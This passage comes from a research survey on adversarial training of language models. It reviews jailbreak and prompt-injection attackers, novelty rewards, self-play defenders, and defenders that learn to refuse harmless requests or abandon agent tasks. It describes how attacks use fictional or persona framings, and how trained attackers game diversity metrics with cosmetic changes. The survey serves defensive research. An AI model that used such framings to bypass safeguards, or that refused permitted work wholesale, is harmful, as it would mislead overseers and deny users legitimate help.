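The CHASE attacker succeeded less often, but the harmful answers it obtained were more convincing and specific. It also wasn't especially varied, and relied largely on fictional framings. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that many other jailbreaks use the same framings, which would explain how a defender could learn a broadly useful response from them.

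On a separate test, attacks transferred from PAIR never succeeded against the CHASE defender, but 27.8% of hand-written jailbreaks that assign the model a persona did. The experiment used only one 8-billion-parameter model, and it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the attacks' quality and how much from their overlap with the test attacks.

### When strength helps and when variety matters more

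The results seem to conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. HarmBench averages over a fixed set of prompts, whereas *PIPETTE* reports the most successful of three attacks. Suppose a defender resists 70% of northern attacks and 40% of southern ones. Training against a stronger northern attacker raises resistance to northern attacks to 95% but leaves resistance to southern ones unchanged. On a test with equal numbers of each, average resistance rises from 55% to 67.5%, but an attacker free to choose still attacks from the south and succeeds 60% of the time.

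Damianakis and Psounis (2026) make the general point in *AutoPI* that a defence is only as strong as its resistance to the best remaining attack technique. They also cite an experiment in which a search that only exploited known successes had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. A developer who chose the search with the higher success rate would get less than a third as many vulnerabilities to fix.

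An attacker's strength matters most when the defender already resists nearly every attack, because a weak attacker then exposes few failures. This may partly explain why Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, found that defenders trained against attackers that kept learning were more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against frozen attackers. Once an attacker succeeds regularly, further successes with the same strategy probably improve the defender less, and a developer gains more from attacks that work differently.

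How much varied training attacks help depends on what the defender learns from each attack and what it will face later. SecAlign, a defence that Damianakis and Psounis describe, trained a model on only two simple kinds of injection, and the model resisted stronger attacks it hadn't seen. Attackers later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign, by adapting their attacks to it.

A cleaner test of variety would hold the number of training attacks fixed and change only the range of strategies. Damianakis and Psounis cite a jailbreak study that did this and found that a wider range improved resistance to unseen attacks. A test of strength would hold the strategies fixed and change only how well the attacker carries them out. Bullwinkel and colleagues came closest to this by changing the attacker's size, but without measuring both attackers' variety, they can't separate the effects of strength and variety.

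## Can the defender win by refusing everything?

A language model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The imaginary car stayed parked because too many of its scenes ended in an unavoidable crash, but a language model can learn to refuse everything even when it could answer harmless requests, if nothing in its training rewards answering them.

### A proof of safety

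In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. They also proved a theorem about where such training should end up. In their idealised game, the attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and a reward model scores the exchange between −1 and 1. The defender is rewarded for a high score and the attacker for a low one.

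- An unsafe reply scores −1.
- A safe reply scores 0 or more.
- A refusal scores exactly 0, whatever the prompt, because it is safe but unhelpful.

The theorem says that at a Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's expected score is −1.
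3. A defender that refused everything would score 0 against the same attacker.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

The guarantee covers prompts that the attacker never sends, because at equilibrium the attacker has no better prompt available. So at an exact equilibrium, it does no harm if the attacker has settled on a single prompt. But Liu and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model.

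The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt. Language models usually sample their replies, and for such a defender the proof guarantees only an average score of at least 0 on each prompt. If a safe answer to some prompt scores 1 and an unsafe one scores −1, a defender that answered it unsafely 40% of the time would still average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

### A useless defender also passes

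The proof uses the always-refusing defender only as a comparison, but *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) points out that always refusing can itself be an equilibrium strategy. Suppose the attacker can send either a harmful request, for which no safe reply scores above 0, or a harmless question, for which a helpful answer scores 1.

| Defender | Score on the harmful request | Score on the harmless question |
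| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Answers everything | −1 | 1 |
| Refuses only the harmful request | 0 | 1 |

If the attacker always sends the harmful request, a defender that refuses everything scores 0 and can't do better. The attacker can't do better either, because a refusal scores 0 on both prompts. Neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

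The general proof needs the same two conditions: a refusal is always worth 0, and the defender can't average more than 0 against the attacker's prompts. La Malfa and colleagues consider attackers close to a reference attacker that meets the second condition. They measure closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each prompt's probability, and prove that the defender's expected score changes by at most twice that distance.

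However, closeness alone doesn't make refusing everything the defender's best strategy. If the attacker in the example sent the harmless question 5% of the time, the distance would be 0.05 and the bound 0.1. A defender that answered the question would earn 0.05, more than it would earn by refusing everything. The proof therefore has to assume outright that the attacker leaves the defender nothing to gain.

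An attacker trained only to lower the defender's score has a reason to avoid harmless questions if the defender answers them well, because good answers raise the score. If the defender refuses everything, every prompt yields the same score, so the attacker may drift back to sending harmless ones. The defender could then raise its score by answering them.

An ideal defender, at the other extreme, gives the best possible reply to every prompt. In equilibrium, its opponent sends only requests for which the best safe score is 0, so this defender also scores 0. Any defender between these extremes that never replies unsafely can also be part of an equilibrium. All of these defenders have a score, exploitability and attack success rate of 0, so these measures can't distinguish the ideal defender from one that refuses everything.

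### Harmful requests in harmless pieces

The problem gets worse when an attack is spread over several requests. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies mosaic attacks, in which each request is innocent but the answers together are harmful. In its game, the defender scores −1 if the whole conversation causes harm and 0 otherwise. The paper assumes that a conversation in which the defender refuses every request is never harmful, so refusing everything earns the highest possible score no matter which prompts the attacker sends.

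Refusal can also be the only safe choice. Suppose the same request completes a harmful plan in one conversation and is ordinary in another. A defender that sees only the latest request must treat both cases alike, so it can avoid all harm only by refusing both. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, no fixed number of recent requests is enough to tell such cases apart, because the request that matters may have come earlier.

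Their alternative is to consider only defenders that never cause harm and choose the one that is most helpful in the worst case. Such a defender must remember whatever affects safety. If m fragments are relevant, an exact memory may have to distinguish 2ᵐ combinations. For ten fragments that is 1,024 combinations, though ten bits are enough to store which fragments have appeared.

### One model in both roles

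Self-RedTeam uses the same weights for the attacker and the defender and changes only the instructions. Neither side can therefore change its strategy independently, as each could in the idealised game. Liu and colleagues chose this design to save memory and to let the model find its own blind spots. La Malfa and colleagues argue that sharing weights weakens the pressure on the defender.

If the attacker sends prompt a, the defender replies d, and the exchange scores r, the combined update to the weights follows the average of

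r · [∇ log p(d | a) − ∇ log p(a)].

Moving the weights in the direction of a ∇ term makes that term's text more likely. When the defender resists an attack and r is positive, the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. When an attack succeeds and r is −1, the update makes the unsafe reply less likely and the attack more likely.

Two separate models would learn in these directions too. Sharing adds side effects, which a version of La Malfa and colleagues' calculation can isolate. Let g_D be the defender's part of the update and g_A the attacker's part. A small defender step of size η changes the attacker's expected reward by about

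η(g_A · g_D − |g_D|²).

The |g_D|² term is what the attacker loses by facing a better defender, and it would be there with separate models. The g_A · g_D term exists only because the weights are shared. If it is negative, learning to defend also makes the model worse at writing attacks, but it could also be positive. The equation therefore shows only that sharing weights can weaken the attacker.

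Liu and colleagues found that the attacker began refusing to write attacks in some runs with Llama models, which is some direct evidence of interference. The defender gets little practice from such an attacker.

La Malfa and colleagues propose freezing the original model and training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each role. They compared the result with Self-RedTeam using 100 harmful requests per test.

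| Attacker | Target | Success, 3 billion parameters | Success, 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared weights | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapter | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Shared weights | Defender with separate adapter | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapter | Defender with shared weights | 17% | 18% |

The first two rows use the same target, so they show that the attackers with their own adapters were stronger. The attacker and the defender both change in the last two rows, so those rows can't show how much of the gap is due to each.

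Separate tests of the defenders are less favourable to the fix. At 3 billion parameters, HarmBench attacks succeeded on 8.8% of attempts against the defender with its own adapter and 15.6% against the one with shared weights. At 7 billion, both rates were 15.6%. At 14 billion, the rate was lower for the shared-weights defender, at 5.6% compared with 9.3%. The comparison also changes two things at once, because Self-RedTeam trains all of the model's weights and the new method trains only small adapters.

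### Rewarding help on harmless requests

The usual way to prevent blanket refusal is to include harmless requests in training and reward the defender for answering them. In the version of Self-RedTeam that Liu and colleagues ran, half the starting prompts were harmless. The defender gained points for a harmless reply and lost them for a harmful one. It also gained points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and lost them for the opposite.

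If each part is worth 1 point, a refusal scores 2 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one, while a good answer to the harmless one scores 2. When half the requests are harmful, refusing everything averages 1 and the ideal defender averages 2, so refusing everything is no longer a best response.

The attacker also rewrites some harmless prompts to look suspicious, and it is rewarded if the defender refuses them. An extra reward discourages it from making these prompts harmful. Including harmless prompts is especially important when the attacker uses few strategies. If every harmful request is framed as fiction, the defender can succeed by refusing all fiction, unless it also receives harmless requests framed that way.

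The remedy creates a gap in the safety theorem. The proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything and is guaranteed a score of 0. Liu and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies if the rule against refusing harmless requests is treated as a limit on the defender's strategies. But that limit excludes the always-refusing defender the proof relies on. The proof would need to replace it with a defender that refuses every harmful request and answers harmless ones, which exists only if it can tell the two kinds of request apart. Mosaic attacks show that this is sometimes impossible.

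### How much do trained defenders still refuse?

XSTest, a common check for excessive refusal, contains 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, like a question about killing a computer process. Both teams used it to measure how often Qwen2.5 models answered before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Model size | Liu and colleagues, before and after | La Malfa and colleagues, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
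| 3 billion | 87.2%, 89.0% | 96.0%, 93.2% |
| 7 billion | 94.8%, 96.0% | 91.2%, 88.8% |
| 14 billion | 95.6%, 96.3% | 98.4%, 96.8% |

The teams disagree about whether training made the models more or less willing to answer. Their scores for the same untrained 3-billion-parameter model differ by almost nine points, so changes of one to three points can't settle the question. It is also unclear whether separate adapters help, because La Malfa and colleagues give two scores for their own 7-billion-parameter defender, 88.4%, which is below the untrained model's score, and 91.5%, which is above it.

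XSTest can also miss a serious problem. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and tested each version on disguised requests from WildJailbreak, both harmful and harmless. Some versions wrote private reasoning before each reply. One version also learned to imitate the original model's good answers to harmless prompts.

| Training | Harmful WildJailbreak requests that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | XSTest prompts answered |
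| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.5% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 2.4% | 52.8% | 98.5% |
| Self-play with private reasoning | 14.0% | 85.2% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with private reasoning and imitation | 21.4% | 93.6% | 94.9% |

A developer choosing by either attack success rate or XSTest would pick the model that refused almost half of the harmless disguised requests. Training rewarded all three versions for answering harmless requests, so that reward alone doesn't prevent heavy refusal. Private reasoning made much less difference for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which answered about 95% of these requests with or without it.

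The two tests can also differ in the other direction. Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, a defence that trains a model against disturbances to its internal activity. On the same Llama model, it cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks to 2.3%. The model still answered 82.4% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, but it complied with only one of the 250 XSTest prompts.

More recent defenders still refuse more harmless prompts after training, as the AdvGRPO defender trained against the larger attacker did. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues used separate adapters in the mosaic experiments and included harmless prompts in the training data. On WildJailbreak, training a Qwen model cut the attack success rate from 15.4% to 7.3% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.4% to 6.7%. For a Gemma model, the attack success rate fell by 5.9 percentage points and refusals of harmless prompts rose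 by 10.5, although the refusal rate varied widely between the three saved versions they tested.

A defender can also become less useful without refusing. Liu and colleagues compared models' answers to ordinary instructions with those of a strong reference model. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model won 36.9% of these comparisons before training and 21.0% after self-play with private reasoning. Adding imitation raised the win rate to 38.1%. After self-play without private reasoning, the rate was 37.7%, so the loss seems to come more from the reasoning format than from the contest with the attacker.

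### Agents that stop working

Refusal is the wrong response to a prompt injection, because the user's request is harmless. The agent should ignore the hidden instruction and finish the task. *PIPETTE* measures how adversarial training affects agents' ability to finish tasks, using 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. The table shows how many the agents completed.

| Agent | Attacks used in training | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
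| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 60 | 53 | 48 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 60 | 59 | 52 |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 39 | 29 | 15 |
| Llama-8B | PISmith | 39 | 25 | 16 |

In the worst case, Llama-8B's completion rate fell from 40.21% to 15.46%. Supervised training produced the more robust defender in all four comparisons on held-out attacks, but it also harmed ordinary work the most. Some of that robustness may come from agents doing less overall, including less of what the attacker wants.

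Both training methods already included the usual remedy against refusing everything. The supervised agents also trained on tasks without injections, and reinforcement learning gave no reward for an unfinished task. The researchers suspect that supervised agents learn to stop whenever their data contains text phrased as a command, and get no feedback when they depart from the recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent gets a reward of 0 whether it quits early or obeys the attacker, so it can't tell from the reward which mistake it made.

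*PIPETTE* therefore adds more detailed feedback. Before each action, the agent checks its data for instructions and checks that its plan serves the user's task, and a judge rewards it for doing so. Training also scores each token the agent writes by comparing its probability under two added instructions:

score = log [p(token | ignore the injection) / p(token | obey the injection)].

A positive score means that the token suits an agent that is ignoring the attack, and training makes that token more likely. Developers can compute this score because they know where they put the injection. The deployed agent receives neither instruction.

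The researchers compared this method with the simpler ones on a single collection of attacks. Llama-8B completed 39 of the 97 tasks before any training, 29 after supervised training, 34 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 40 with the new method. For Qwen3-4B, the counts were 60, 57, 58 and 63. Adding only the reasoning checks to ordinary reinforcement learning gained Qwen3-4B one task, and adding the token scores as well gained it four more. These differences are small, but two larger models also lost only one task each with the new method.

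Performance under attack is a harder test. Against TAP, the full method reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3.6-27B from 40% to 2.5%. The agent also finished the user's task less often, in 87.5% of the 40 test cases, down from 97.5%.

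## Does rewarding the attacker for variety work?

An attacker rewarded only for success gains little by looking for a second strategy once it has found one that works. Several teams have therefore added a reward for variety. Their methods differ mainly in whether they measure variety in the choice of each word, the text of the whole attack or the strategy behind it. Few of the experiments tested whether a defender trained on the resulting attacks resists held-out ones. This is the best test of a method, because a high diversity score doesn't show that the defender has learned more.

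### Randomness in individual words

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The entropy of that distribution is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of H to the training objective, so the attacker gains something by staying unpredictable.

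Bullwinkel and colleagues adapted such a bonus from PISmith. It applied only when the attacker's average entropy fell below 2, and only to the first five tokens of an attack, where they expected the attacker to choose its strategy. Its weight was hard to tune. A maximum of 0.1 kept entropy at a moderate level, but at 0.15 the bonus overwhelmed the reward for success and the attacker wrote incoherent text.

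They also tried on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), which doesn't use a bonus. It estimates whether training on each token will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the two groups of updates so that their effects on entropy cancel out. The table compares three attackers after 200 training steps.

| Measure | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
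| Average distance between attacks on one request | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus for variety added some documentaries, screenplays and training courses to the usual thrillers, but lowered the attacker's success rate by about ten points. Every attack still placed the harmful request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. The OPEFO attacker kept to crime fiction. OPEFO made only small corrections because the two groups of updates were already nearly balanced.

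An attacker's text can be highly random even when it uses only one strategy. An attacker that picks evenly among 1,000 wordings of the same crime story has an entropy of log 1,000, or about 6.9, over the whole text, the same as an attacker that picks evenly among 1,000 unrelated strategies.

### Distance from earlier attacks

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues brought novelty rewards into red teaming in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. The idea comes from work on exploration, in which a learning agent earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. If x is an attack and R(y) measures how harmful the defender's answer y is, their attacker maximises the average of

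R(y) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x),

along with an entropy bonus and the usual KL penalty. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of novelty. B₁ is the negative of the attack's overlap with earlier attacks, counted in short sequences of words. B₂ compares meanings with the help of an encoder φ:

B₂(x) = −Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)),

where the sum runs over all earlier attacks x′ and the cosine is highest when two texts have the most similar encodings. Each time the attacker repeats itself, the repeated attack becomes less rewarding. An adapting defender creates the same incentive in the two-route game, but here it exists even if the defender is frozen.

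When the defender was GPT-2, a small model that continues a given text, the attacker trained with novelty rewards drew about as many toxic replies as one trained without them, and its attacks were more varied. On tasks where the defender follows instructions, its attacks were more varied and drew more toxic replies. However, the researchers measured variety with word overlap and encoder distance, the same two quantities they had used in the reward.

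In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) began by having a language model write a long list of varied goals for the attacker, along with a question for grading success on each. The resulting attacks scored well on the usual diversity measures, but the attacker often relied on a small set of tactics.

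Beutel and colleagues therefore had the attacker write a series of attacks while seeing its earlier attempts. They rewarded each attack for succeeding and for differing from the earlier ones, mainly in style or tactics. They report that the attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier methods and remained effective. This result is about attackers, though they recommend combining red teaming with adversarial training.

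### How attackers game a novelty reward

Suppose an attack's reward is its success rate minus λ times its average similarity to earlier attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Similarity | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar strategy | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 − 0.9λ |
| New strategy | 50% | 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.4λ |
| Familiar strategy, disguised | 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.4λ |

If λ is above 0.2, the new strategy earns more than the familiar one without a disguise, but the disguised familiar strategy earns more than either at any positive λ. A larger novelty reward won't help if the attacker can lower its similarity score without changing what makes the attack work.

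This happened to RL-Hammer, the prompt-injection attacker that Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues introduced in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025). They trained it with several novelty rewards and scored each resulting attacker on all the measures. Lower similarity means more variety.

| Similarity penalised in training | Word overlap | Encoder similarity | Language-model judge | Attack success rate |
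| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Encoder similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Language-model judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Each attacker greatly improved the score it trained on. The one penalised for word overlap almost eliminated the overlap, but its encoder similarity rose. The researchers read the attacks and found that this attacker had varied its capital letters and wording. The attacker penalised for encoder similarity had put an irrelevant question in front of the same injection. The language model judge gave those attacks a similarity of only 0.01, so using such a judge doesn't by itself prevent gaming.

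A defender trained on such attacks might learn to ignore odd capitals and irrelevant questions, but it would encounter few new strategies. Wen and colleagues also noticed that training runs with different random seeds could settle on different strategies. The attacker could therefore learn other strategies, even though each run tended to converge on one.

### A grid with one attack per cell

Another approach is to name the kinds of attack in advance and look for one of each. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, keep their attacks in a grid, called an archive. One axis might be the category of harm and the other the style of attack. Their search repeats four steps:

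1. Choose a stored attack and a cell to improve.
2. Have a language model rewrite the attack to fit that cell, and discard rewrites that are too close to the original wording.
3. Send the new attack to the defender.
4. Keep the new attack if the cell is empty or if a judge prefers its result to that of the attack already there.

The method builds on MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search algorithm. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a follow-up, describes the original replacement rule, under which a new solution competes only with the one in its own cell. A weaker attack therefore stays in the archive if it is the best of its kind. The rule removes the competition that narrowed Tava's attackers, whose training suppressed attacks that worked only slightly less often than the favourite.

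One drawback is that somebody has to choose the kinds of attack. Beutel and colleagues point out that this takes more human curation, and a strategy that nobody thought of has no cell in the grid. A full grid can also exaggerate variety. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which describes the same method, an attack that works for one category of harm may need only small changes to work for another. That speeds up the search, but one trick could fill a whole row of the grid.

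Damianakis and Psounis use finer categories based only on how an attacker constructs an injection. Their taxonomy has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Their program, AutoPI, writes an attack for every sub-technique in each scenario and then reworks the ones that fail. Against a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, it found a working attack for more than 90% of the techniques, while no competing method exceeded 65%. The comparison favours AutoPI somewhat, because the same taxonomy guides its search and defines the score. The comparison also measures only the attacks, not how much a defender would learn from them.

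### Rewarding strategies that earlier attacks don't explain

*PIPETTE* learns its categories from the attacks themselves. Its researchers had compared earlier attackers with a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the components in a dictionary of strategies explain a new injection. They also turned that score into a reward. The attacker receives a bonus of

success × (1 − explanation score),

where success is 1 or 0, and the program rebuilds the dictionary from the attacker's own successful injections every 25 training steps.

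An injection that works and has an explanation score of 0.75 earns a bonus of 0.25. A failed injection earns nothing, so the attacker can't collect the bonus by writing nonsense that no component explains. The bonus has half the weight of the ordinary reward for success.

The program rebuilds the dictionary because an attacker facing a fixed one could find a single new strategy and collect the bonus for it indefinitely. If the dictionary came only from recent attacks, the attacker could return to an old strategy once it was no longer included. The program therefore keeps its descriptions of earlier strategies and adds new ones only if their explanation scores are below 0.5, which also stops near-copies from crowding out rare strategies.

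The reward is harder to earn with new wording. But because the grading is so strict, an attacker may still be able to earn the full bonus by adding one unfamiliar element to an old strategy, at least until the next rebuild.

### Did the new reward produce better defenders?

The researchers trained defenders on the new collection using the same two methods as in their comparison of earlier attackers, and tested them on the same 40 AgentDojo task pairs. The table shows how many pairs were broken by the most successful of three held-out attacks.

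| Agent and training method | Best result with an earlier attacker | New-strategy reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 2 |

The new collection did better in all four rows, even though each row compares it with whichever earlier collection gave the better result. The differences are only three to six pairs, and the rows aren't independent because they all use the same 40 pairs. Still, this comparison tests the defender, which most work on novelty rewards doesn't do.

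The attackers differed in more than their rewards. At each step, the new attacker worked on 12 task pairs with six attempts each, while the earlier ones worked on only four pairs with more attempts at each. Over 250 steps, the new attacker visited each of the 560 training pairs about five times on average, compared with about twice for the others. More visits give an attacker more chances to break each task and could expose it to more varied situations. Running the new attacker with the bonus set to zero would separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of the extra visits, but the researchers don't report such a test.

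Their ablation instead removes parts of the defender's training, always using the new collection. The table shows how Qwen3-4B did against ChatInject.

| Defender's training | Attack success rate | User's task completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.57% | 45.48% |
| With reasoning checks | 2.38% | 56.90% |
| With reasoning checks and token scores | 1.43% | 58.10% |

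Training with the simplest reward produced almost all of the gain in robustness. The reasoning checks mainly helped the agent finish its work.

Fixed attacks do not distinguish the strongest defences well. On AgentDojo, the complete method cut the average success rate of five fixed attacks against Llama-8B from 13.48% to 0.43%. Meta-SecAlign, whose training injections came from templates or human designers, reached 0.81% on the same model. The gap is larger under attacks that adapt to the defender. The table gives success rates for two such attacks, TAP and Genetic, on the 40 pairs.

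| Agent | Defence | TAP | Genetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | Complete method | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Complete method | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Complete method | 5% | 10% |

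SecOPD trains an agent to act like a copy of itself that sees the data without the injection. The three defences use different training methods as well as different attacks, so variety may account for only part of the gap. The adaptive attackers used a small, 4-billion-parameter model to write their injections, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers with a larger budget might succeed more often. The researchers collected attacks only once, against the undefended agent, so training did not address weaknesses that appear only after the agent has been hardened.

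### Sampling in proportion to reward

The methods described so far add a term to the reward, which the attacker then tries to maximise. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) instead learns to produce each possible output with a probability proportional to its reward, so two attacks with equal reward should appear equally often.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, applied this to prompts that draw toxic answers. In simplified form, their reward for an attack x is

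R(x) = t(x)^(1/β) · p0(x)^(1/γ),

where t(x) is the probability, according to a classifier, that the defender's answer is toxic, and p0(x) is the attack's probability under the original language model. The second factor favours natural text. The constants β and γ control how sharply each factor separates good attacks from slightly worse ones.

If Z is the total reward of all possible attacks, the target is p(x) = R(x)/Z. Training estimates Z and minimises

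[log Z + log p(x) − log R(x)]².

Suppose only two attacks work and each has a reward of 1, so Z is 2. If the attacker uses each half the time, both losses are zero. If it uses them 99% and 1% of the time, the common attack has a loss of about 0.5 and the rare one a loss of about 15. An attacker that maximised expected reward would get the same expected reward from either split.

When γ = 1, the target is the optimal policy of a KL-penalised attacker whose reward is log t(x), so its attacks are varied only if β isn't too small. If two equally natural attacks have toxicity probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the first is 1.1 times as likely as the second under the target at β = 1, but about 130,000 times as likely at β = 0.01.

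The two setups differ more in their training process than in their target. Lee and colleagues also train on attacks stored from earlier in the run, so a successful attack can keep influencing the attacker after it has become rare. In the idealised learner that Sinha and colleagues studied, the update to an attack's probability shrinks as that probability falls.

The flow network was sensitive to β and tended to give up either success or variety. The researchers therefore added a second stage. They collected all the attacks that passed minimum scores for toxicity and naturalness, then trained the original language model to imitate them all. Every attack counts equally in this training, so small differences in reward no longer matter. They trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-trained model, then tried the attacks on ten other models.

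| Attacker | Toxic answers, Gemma-2b-it | Toxic answers, ten other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward without a novelty term | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 90.8% on one |
| Novelty reward and entropy bonus | 0% | 0% |
| Flow network | 11.6% | 4.5–43.6% |
| Flow network with second stage | 85.2% | 22.9–77.2% |

The attacker without a novelty term wrote almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt failed on nine of the ten other models. The novelty-seeking attacker, which used Hong and colleagues' method, found nothing that worked on Gemma-2b-it or a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. However, Hong and colleagues report getting toxic answers from a safety-trained Llama 2 model with the same method. How well novelty rewards work may therefore depend heavily on the set-up, especially when successful attacks are rare.

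Flow networks can collapse too. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, report that their training is unstable and that the unreliable rewards in red teaming speed up the collapse. Part of their remedy is to avoid estimating Z. For any two attacks, the target requires

p(x)/p(x′) = R(x)/R(x′),

so Z cancels out and the attacker can learn from pairs. They also filter noisy rewards and discourage gibberish, and they report attacks that are both more effective and more varied.

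To test what a defender learns, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse 1,024 prompts each, with a different attacker supplying each copy's prompts. The copy trained on the two-stage flow network's prompts was the most robust to unseen prompts from the other reinforcement-learning attackers. None of the other five copies could withstand the two-stage attacker.

The most useful comparison is with the copy trained on nearly identical prompts. Both attackers usually succeeded against the original model, so a lack of successful training attacks can't explain why that copy did worse. But one prompt repeated with hardly any changes is an extreme case of collapse, so beating it is weak evidence of how much variety is enough. Some of the held-out tests were also easy because one opponent had a single prompt and another had none that worked. The best defender kept its scores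 on six general-ability tests, but those tests don't measure how often it refuses harmless requests, which is a serious gap for a model fine-tuned on refusals.

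## Does training against many opponents solve the problem?

In the two-route game, alternating training keeps cycling through the same strategies because each side responds only to its opponent's latest strategy. A defender that has just switched to guarding south gains nothing from remembering how to guard north. An obvious remedy is to keep the old opponents and train against all of them.

### Responding to an opponent's whole history

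George Brown proposed a procedure of this kind, called fictitious play, in 1949, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts. Each side counts how often its opponent has taken each action so far, then plays the best response to that mix of actions. Suppose both sides of the two-route game start with north, and choose north whenever the two routes look equally good.

| Round | Attacker goes | Defender guards | Attacker's share of north so far | Defender's share of north so far |
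| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | North | North | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | South | North | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | South | North | 33% | 100% |
| 4 | South | South | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | South | South | 20% | 60% |
| 6 | South | South | 17% | 50% |
| 7 | North | South | 29% | 43% |
| 8 | North | South | 38% | 38% |
| 9 | North | South | 44% | 33% |
| 10 | North | South | 50% | 30% |

Both shares keep swinging above and below one half, but the swings shrink from about 7 percentage points either side around round 100 to about 0.7 points around round 10,000.

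In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951), Robinson proved that this works in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The most an opponent can gain against a player's average behaviour approaches the value of the game. The guarantee doesn't cover the player's latest strategy. In round 10 the defender still guards a single route, and an attacker who knew which one would always get through. To benefit from the theorem, a developer would have to store every past defender and deploy one at random each time.

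Convergence can also be slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. At that rate, cutting the gap to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved the conjecture for games whose payoffs are zero off the diagonal of the table, when ties are broken in a fixed order. Swapping the columns of the two-route game gives it that form. But *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) constructs a game with ten strategies per side where the gap shrinks no faster than 1/t^(1/3). At that rate, the same reduction takes a thousand times as many rounds. Such games may be unusual, since *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) notes that experiments had long suggested Karlin's rate.

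The order of moves also matters. Berger writes in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that textbooks describe a slightly different order of updating from the one Brown used. Robinson allowed both simultaneous and alternating updates, and noticed that alternating updates seemed to converge faster in numerical examples. They also converge faster in the two-route game. If the attacker moves first in each round and the defender counts that move before choosing, both shares return to exactly one half every six rounds.

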